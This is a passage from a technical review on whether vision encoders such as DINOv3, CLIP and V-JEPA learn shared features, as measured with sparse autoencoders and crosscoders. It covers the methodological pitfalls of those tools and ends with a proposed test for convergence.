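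This result can still fail if the strengths vary too much. If another encoder gives the kind of animal a strength of 0.9 and the other three attributes 0.25 each, two photographs that share only the kind of animal have a signal of 0.81, while two that share the other three attributes have a signal of 0.19. This reverses the first encoder's order, although both encoders represent the same attributes. The proof rules this out by assuming a limit on how much the strengths can vary. DINOv2's perspective features and SigLIP's features for writing suggest that the limit doesn't always hold for real encoders, since an attribute can be strong in one and almost absent in another.

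The evidence for the noise part comes from text. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models on common English words and found that agreement fell steadily as the words became rarer. The drop was roughly in line with 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency. The error of an average shrinks at the same rate as data is added. The pattern held within a single type of word, such as nouns. It is harder to count how often an image encoder has seen a certain kind of scene. However, across all 435 pairs of models, agreement tended to be higher when even the model trained on less data had seen many images.

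This account is an alternative to the explanation based on pointwise mutual information. The researchers doubt that explanation partly because it requires vectors of at most a few thousand numbers to encode how often billions of inputs occur together, and they know of no evidence that the vectors do so. A short list of attributes for each image would fit more easily.

### Do the shared features matter most?

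The studies seem to disagree about whether shared features are also the most important. Thasarathan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between how often a feature was active in all three encoders at once and its importance for reconstruction. The correlation was 0.89 among features that were jointly active at least 1,000 times. But in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, the study of 162 models, removing a widely shared dimension harmed the fit to a model's similarity table about as much as removing a rare one.

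The two studies define importance differently. Thasarathan and colleagues use a feature's energy, the squared length of its average contribution to the vectors:

Energy(k) = ‖E[zₖ] · dₖ‖².

Energy is high for features that are active often, even if they do little to distinguish one image from another. For example, if one feature has a strength of 1 on every patch and another has a strength of 10 on 1% of patches, and both have directions of length 1, the first has an energy of 1 and the second only 0.01. The first never varies, so a constant offset could replace it without making the reconstruction worse. The second has a variance of 0.99, which the reconstruction would lose if the feature were removed.

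The measure of sharing also depends on how often a feature is active, because it counts joint activations. Suppose that, for each of two features, half of the activations are common to all encoders. If one feature is active on 10,000 patches and the other on 100, they have 5,000 and 50 joint activations. If their activations are equally strong, the first also has 10,000 times the energy. Energy and the measure of sharing would therefore correlate strongly even if common and rare features were shared to the same degree.

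Mahner and colleagues avoid both problems. They measure a dimension's importance by what the model loses without it, and sharing by how closely it matches its counterparts in the other models. But with only 50 dimensions per model, each covers a lot, so importance may vary less among them than among 6,144 features. Their dimensions also describe whole images of single objects, whereas the USAE's features describe patches.

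For CLIP's features, Cornet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between total activity and the strength of the best match in SigLIP 2. Total activity, like energy, tends to be higher for frequent features, but a correlation doesn't automatically rise with the number of activations. The two dictionaries were also separate, so training did not favour shared features. This suggests that frequent features tend to be better shared, although total activity accounts for only about 13% of the variation in match strength.

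A feature's importance can also be measured by its effect on a classifier's decision. Zhu and Luo trained a linear classifier on each encoder and ranked the features by their contribution to the correct class. With only the ten highest-ranked features from the common dictionary, the classifier's output matched its output with the full dictionary 62 to 88% of the time. With those ten removed, the outputs matched only 26 to 48% of the time. Private features had much less effect. The shared features are therefore important for naming objects, which the supervised ViT was trained to do and for which captions are also useful. Perspective and depth might matter more in a test of distance or shape.

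## How far can a sparse dictionary be trusted as a test of convergence?

A dictionary's features depend on both the encoder and how researchers train the dictionary. Two similar encoders can look different because their dictionaries divide up the same information differently, and two different encoders can look alike because the dictionaries' training loss pushed their features towards a common code. Much of the evidence on both errors comes from language models.

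### Two dictionaries for the same encoder

SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same vectors from a small language model, Pythia 160M, in the same order. Each dictionary had about 33,000 entries. They counted an entry as shared if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its counterpart in the other dictionary, both in the weights that detect the feature and in the direction that rebuilds it. Only 42% of the entries were shared. In larger dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

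Adding more runs increased the overlap only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the entries in one dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these entries had a clear meaning, so they weren't just noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run responded to fragments of longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary divides up a network's vectors in a useful way but doesn't list every feature the network uses. They also found that TopK SAEs, the type most vision studies use, were less stable than older SAEs with a sparsity penalty.

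Vision dictionaries have the same problem. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed. After one-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm, the average cosine similarity between two dictionaries was only about 0.5. They took this to suggest that roughly half of the concepts recur and the rest are new. However, the average would also be 0.5 if every concept had a match with a similarity of 0.5, so it doesn't show how many concepts recur.

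This instability affects how to interpret the finding by Thasarathan and colleagues that only 23 to 38% of their universal features reappear in separately trained dictionaries. A second dictionary trained on the same encoder would also lack many of the first one's features, so 100% is the wrong standard. The study lacks a control that measures how many of one DINOv2 dictionary's features reappear in another DINOv2 dictionary under the same matching rule.

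Archetypal SAEs reduce the instability by restricting where a direction can point. If the rows of A are real vectors from the encoder, the dictionary is

D = WA,

where the entries of W are not negative and each row of W adds up to 1. Every direction is therefore a weighted average of vectors that the encoder has actually produced. An ordinary SAE can place a direction anywhere, including in regions that no image reaches. A relaxed version allows small departures from the averages. According to Fel, Lubana and colleagues, the method is about as stable as older forms of dictionary learning and rebuilds the vectors about as well as standard SAEs.

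Stability doesn't guarantee correctness, though. A method that always chose the same arbitrary directions would be perfectly stable. The restriction rules out many alternative dictionaries, but the remaining one may not match the features the encoder uses.

### How joint training can create shared features

A joint dictionary has a limited number of entries, so training favors features that encoders share. Suppose a feature lowers one encoder's reconstruction error by 3 and adds 1 to the sparsity penalty, for a net gain of 2. If it does the same for a second encoder, the total gain is 6 − 2 = 4. A feature used by only one encoder, with the same penalty of 1, would have to lower that encoder's error by more than 5 to produce a larger gain.

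*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a note on preliminary work at Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, uses this argument to explain a result from crosscoders trained on two versions of a language model. Private features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of the private ones responded to unrelated things. The researchers reproduced the difference in activity with artificial data. It appeared with 700 true features and 1,024 dictionary entries, but not with 450 features and 4,096 entries. When space is short, a crosscoder apparently learns a private entry only if it covers several features.

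Such mixing could also affect vision dictionaries. SigLIP's private feature for star shapes and the word "star" is probably not an accident, because the two have an obvious shared meaning. A private feature that combined stars with staircases would be more suspicious. Checking whether the same combination appears in a dictionary trained on SigLIP alone would help to decide whether it was an accident.

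Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the bias on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two models. All three crosscoder designs learned the private concepts later in training than the shared ones. Their own design, which reserves entries for each model, recovered more of the private concepts but usually also produced more false ones, including shared concepts that it labelled as private.

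Evidence from real networks is less clear, because nobody knows their true features. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, a standard crosscoder classed many features of two separately trained language models as shared, although their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati conclude that crosscoders overstate sharing when the models' vectors differ greatly. But separately trained models have no common set of axes, so comparing these directions can't show whether the models share a feature.

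As a better control, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains crosscoders on pairs of inputs with a known relation, such as two copies of the same vectors, and also on vectors from two different layers of a language model. The TopK runs produced no private features. That is correct for identical copies, but for the two layers it may mean that the crosscoder missed real differences. Finding no private features in DINOv3 and CLIP would therefore be convincing only if the same method could detect a private feature that researchers had planted.

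### How joint training can create private features

The opposite error, where a shared feature looks private, comes mainly from the sparsity penalty in the original crosscoder. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues identify two ways the penalty can cause this error.

The penalty can shrink a weak direction to nothing. Suppose a feature with strength f has a true length of a in one encoder. Ignoring other features, the crosscoder chooses the length ℓ that minimises the squared error plus the penalty:

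f²(a − ℓ)² + λfℓ, which gives ℓ = a − λ/(2f), or 0 if this is negative.

If a feature has length 1 in CLIP and 0.15 in DINOv3, then with f = 1 and λ = 0.4 those lengths shrink to 0.8 and 0. The crosscoder would class the feature as private to CLIP, although DINOv3 contains it too.

The penalty is also the same for one shared entry as for two private ones. An entry with length 1 in both encoders adds f(1 + 1) = 2f to the penalty. Two entries that are always active together, each with length 1 in only one encoder, add f + f = 2f and rebuild the vectors equally well. A single concept can therefore appear in the dictionary as two private features, one for each encoder.

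Minder and colleagues check for both errors with a method called Latent Scaling. They take a feature that seems private to model A and find the multiple of it that best fits what the crosscoder failed to rebuild in model B. If the fit is good, the penalty has probably shrunk the feature away. They then fit the feature to what the crosscoder did rebuild in B. A good fit there suggests that other entries already represent the same thing.

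When the original crosscoder compared the base and chat versions of the language model Gemma 2 2B, it found 3,176 features that seemed private to the chat version, but most failed the check. Few features failed when BatchTopK replaced the penalty, because BatchTopK doesn't push weak directions to zero, and two private entries take up two places where one shared entry would take up one. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a more recent comparison of language models, uses BatchTopK for this reason.

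Latent Scaling can't be applied unchanged to DINOv3 and CLIP. It fits a direction from one model to the other's vectors, which makes sense for two versions of the same network but not for encoders with different axes. Researchers could instead keep only the feature's activity and fit a new direction in the second encoder.

### One concept with several directions

Even when image and text vectors share a space, they can represent the same concept by different directions. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, studied four CLIP-type models, which place images and captions in the same space. They trained one SAE on the image vectors and another on the text vectors, then matched features that were active on the same image-caption pairs. In CLIP, the image and text features for baseball had an activity correlation of 0.67, but the cosine similarity between their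 directions was only 0.58. Directions differed even among features whose activity matched very closely.

Some of this difference could come from SAE instability, since directions differ even between dictionaries trained on identical vectors. But when the image and text directions for a concept really do differ, a joint dictionary can hide the fact that the concept is shared. Lee and colleagues proved, for a simplified SAE, that a dictionary with enough room reconstructs best when each direction gets its own entry. The concept then has two entries and looks unshared. With too little room, the SAE merges different directions into one entry. Adding a loss that forces the codes to agree reduces the split but makes reconstruction worse. They recommend training separate SAEs and matching their entries afterwards.

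The study compares images with text, not two image encoders, but the problem should be worse between image encoders, whose axes don't correspond at all. Most joint designs avoid it by giving each entry a separate direction in every encoder. GB-SAE doesn't, which may be one reason Zhu and Luo's common dictionary rarely matched images between encoders.

### Whether visual features are directions

All these methods assume that an encoder's vectors are sums of a few directions. In the most detailed test of this assumption in vision, Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2026) trained an archetypal SAE with 32,000 entries on DINOv2. The SAE explained more than 88% of the variance with an average of only eight active features per token, so the linear description is a good approximation.

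Some of its features are easy to misread. For many ImageNet classes, the features most useful for classification included one that was active everywhere except on the object. This feature looked like a background detector, but it stopped activating when the researchers removed the object, so for the rabbit class it may mean something like "the rabbit is elsewhere in this picture". Matching it to a grass feature in CLIP would be a mistake, even if both were active on the same patches of most rabbit photographs.

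Other results fit the assumption less well. The directions overlapped more than random directions would, and some pointed opposite ways and represented two ends of one scale. A few features that encode position were active almost everywhere instead of on a few patches. Within a single image, the tokens varied smoothly along a small number of dimensions, even after the researchers removed position information.

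Fel, Wang and colleagues propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis as an alternative. Under this hypothesis, a token is a sum of several mixtures, each drawn from a small set of typical examples. A patch of a brown rabbit might combine a mixture of animals that is mostly rabbit, a mixture of colours that is mostly brown and a mixture of textures that is mostly fluffy. A concept is then a region near an example rather than a direction in which one can move indefinitely. Attention produces vectors of this form because each head outputs a weighted average and the layer adds the heads' outputs.

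The evidence is preliminary and comes from one encoder. Straight lines between two tokens left the region where real tokens lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed inside it. About ten typical examples per image also reconstructed that image's tokens at least as well as the sparse autoencoder did.

If the hypothesis is right, the final vectors alone aren't enough to identify the true features. For example, vectors that fill a regular hexagon could come from three features with two extremes each or two features with three extremes each, because the hexagon is exactly the sum of three line segments and also exactly the sum of a triangle and an upside-down copy of it. Two encoders could therefore have identical vectors but different dictionaries, and better SAE training wouldn't show which one is correct. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest using information from inside the network,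 such as the output of each attention head.

The number of active features is uncertain too. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found in *Prisma* that SAEs needed more than 500 active features per patch to describe CLIP about as completely as 12 to 74 active features describe a small language model. Their figure and the figure of eight for DINOv2 come from different kinds of SAE, so the gap may not reflect a difference between the encoders. But if CLIP does need more features, a joint dictionary that allows every encoder 32 per patch would lose more of CLIP's information, and CLIP could appear to lack features that it has.

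### Whether the features mean anything to people

Good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are recognisable concepts. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested three kinds of SAE on patches from DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT. They scored a feature in four steps:

1. A captioning model describes each cell of a 4 × 4 grid laid over the image.
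2. A language model receives the captions for five images that strongly activate the feature, together with its activity in each cell, and describes what the feature responds to.
3. The language model uses this description to predict the feature's activity on ten other images, half of which activate it strongly.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.

The SAEs explained 89 to 99% of the variance, but their average scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Which SAEs were best also depended on the measure of interpretability used. A dictionary could therefore reconstruct CLIP's activations from DINOv3's code very accurately without identifying any visual concept that the two models share.

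The low scores have other possible causes, though. Captions leave out visual detail, and errors in the captions affect every later step. A small survey found a moderate correlation (0.62) between the scores and people's, but it covered only two features and 14 images. The TopK SAEs, which scored worst, also had about 20% of their entries active at once. In a typical vision dictionary, 32 of 6,144 entries are active, or 0.5%. The only SAEs in the study with a similar share, 0.8%, scored between 0.28 and 0.43.

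Dictionaries can also resemble each other because of how researchers trained them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) examined whether SAEs arrange specific concepts under general ones. It found much the same weaknesses for CLIP, DINOv2 and the image encoder of Gemma 4, and attributed them to SAE training. So similar structure in two dictionaries is weak evidence that the encoders are similar. Some differences did come from the encoder. For example, the CLIP dictionary grouped swimming pools with billiard tables, presumably because captions call both "pool".

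### What video adds

A feature should stay active for as long as the thing it represents is visible in a video. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) found in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that the features of standard SAEs often do not. They trained separate TopK SAEs on DINOv2 and VideoMAE, using 10,000 clips from Something-Something v2. For DINOv2, the average correlation between a feature's activity in one frame and the next was 0.277, which is 36% lower than the 0.435 for the encoder's original vectors.

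The cause is the abrupt cutoff in TopK. If k is 2 and three entries have the values 2.00, 1.01 and 1.00, the first two are active. If the last two values change to 1.00 and 1.01 in the next frame, the third entry replaces the second, even though the picture has barely changed. A feature for a hand might be active in frame 3, missing in frame 4 and back in frame 6.

Adding a loss that rewards similar codes at the same position in successive frames made the features steadier. Using this loss and dividing the dictionary into general and detailed features raised the frame-to-frame correlation to as much as 0.462, but the variance explained fell from 45% to 28%. The features were then steadier than the vectors they describe. This could mislead comparisons, because applying the same loss to DINOv3 and V-JEPA could make their features change over time in similar ways even if the encoders' own vectors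 don't.

Dokme and Vishwanath also found a measurement error that would affect any comparison between encoders. Researchers commonly test whether a feature has a single meaning by measuring how similar the clips that activate it most are to each other. When Dokme and Vishwanath measured similarity with each encoder's own vectors, VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.36. The scores were nearly identical, at about 0.68, when they used CLIP's vectors for both. The gap apparently came from how each encoder spreads out its vectors. In a comparison that included CLIP, researchers would need to measure similarity with something other than CLIP.

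Their removal experiment shows that a feature's importance depends on the dictionary as well as the encoder. They trained a linear classifier to recognize actions from the features, then set the ten features with the largest weights to zero. Accuracy fell from 19.1% to 18.1% with the standard dictionary for DINOv2, and from 20.2% to 10.9% with a dictionary trained for steadiness over time. Removing ten random features made no difference with either dictionary.

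Accuracy is also a poor test of whether a dictionary has learned real structure. An SAE with a dictionary of fixed random directions gave almost the same accuracy as a trained one, 19.6% compared with 19.7%, but its reconstructions explained only 58% of the variance, compared with 91% for the trained SAE.

V-JEPA presents a further difficulty because it has no component that turns its vectors back into pixels, as *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out. Researchers have to work out what a feature represents from the clips that activate it. They can do this with Prisma, the open-source toolkit by Joseph and colleagues, which supports the original V-JEPA and can train both SAEs and crosscoders. However, its ready-made SAEs are for CLIP and the original DINO.

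### A test for the three encoders

There is no known dictionary trained jointly on DINOv3, V-JEPA and CLIP. The following test would address most of the problems above:

1. Choose common inputs. Use video clips and still photographs, and report them separately. Include reversed copies of the clips. Keep some clips and photographs out of all training, and never split the frames of one clip between training and testing.
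2. Align the tokens. Join, rather than average, the two DINOv3 tokens that correspond to each V-JEPA token, and do the same for CLIP. Resample the grids where patch sizes differ, subtract each encoder's average vector and bring the vectors to a similar scale.
3. Train several dictionaries. Train separate SAEs on each encoder and match their features by activity on the held-out inputs. Also train joint dictionaries, but compute each encoder's code without access to the others. Repeat everything with several random seeds and several values of k, and keep only features that recur.
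4. Measure the ceiling. Retrain one encoder from new starting weights on the same data and compare it with the original. V-JEPA 2 is the most practical choice because it has the smallest training set. Two dictionaries for the same encoder show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the SAEs.
5. Measure the floor. Repeat the comparison with untrained networks, then with trained networks whose inputs no longer correspond. For the latter, shuffle whole clips and train the dictionary again on the shuffled pairs, since the joint loss might produce common codes even for these.
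6. Plant a known difference. Add an artificial feature to one of two identical copies of an encoder's vectors. If the dictionary doesn't class it as private, a failure to find private features in real encoders means little.
7. Fit a plain linear map from each encoder to the others. If it predicts a supposedly private feature on held-out inputs, the second encoder contains the information and the dictionary missed it. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a similar check on language models. They carried a private feature into the other model with a linear map and tested whether it had the same effect there.
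8. Remove features. Subtract a feature's contribution from the encoder's vectors and test classifiers trained beforehand, without retraining them. Compare the result with removing random features that are equally active.

Removing a feature works best on the original vectors rather than the dictionary's reconstructions, because reconstruction alone can change performance. Joseph and colleagues found that replacing CLIP's vectors with reconstructions sometimes improved its results. Removing a feature from the final layer shows only whether the classifier uses it. To find out whether the encoder itself uses the feature, researchers would have to remove it from an earlier layer and run the remaining layers.

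The ceiling and floor make the scores easier to interpret:

relative agreement = (observed − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If DINOv3 and V-JEPA score 0.30, the higher of the two floors is 0.05, and the retrained copy scores 0.55, the relative agreement is (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.55 − 0.05) = 0.5. The agreement between DINOv3 and V-JEPA would then be halfway between chance and that of two encoders trained in the same way. If the retrained copy scored barely above the floor, the test would be inconclusive.

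A relative agreement near 1 for all three pairs would show that the encoders learn nearly the same features. Convergence also requires agreement to rise as the encoders become more capable, so the test needs several model sizes from each family. DINOv3's smaller models were distilled from its largest one, which makes a trend within that family hard to interpret. Removing a matched feature from two encoders should also cause both to make errors on the same inputs.

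The result would count against full convergence if agreement levelled off well below the ceiling, or fell, as the encoders improved. This evidence would be strongest if the features found in only one encoder recurred in every run, couldn't be predicted by linear maps from the other encoders, and impaired a particular ability when removed. For example, removing such features from V-JEPA might make it worse at recognising reversed clips without affecting object recognition. If agreement were near the ceiling for features of objects but well below it for features of motion, depth or writing, the result would support convergence only for the kinds of information that all three training objectives require.
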